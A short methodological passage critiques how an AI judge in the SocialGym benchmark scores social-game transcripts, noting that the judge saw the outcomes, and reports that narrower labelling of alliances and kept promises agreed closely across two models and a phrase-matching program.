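SocialGym's judge could see who won in the transcripts, so its 92.5 per cent agreement with the results is weak evidence that it judges well. Its average scores also ranked the ten models almost exactly as the Elo ratings did (correlation 0.98), but a judge that only read who won could do as well. Cutting each transcript before the result and asking the judge to score the players again would test whether it relies on the outcome.

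Judges seem more dependable when the question is narrow. For ‌declared alliances and calls for votes, He and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B label the speeches, then compared its results with those from Claude Haiku 5.5 and a program that matches fixed phrases. All three gave rates of kept promises within two percentage points of each other. A hand check confirmed 34 of 40 labels that the program had missed.
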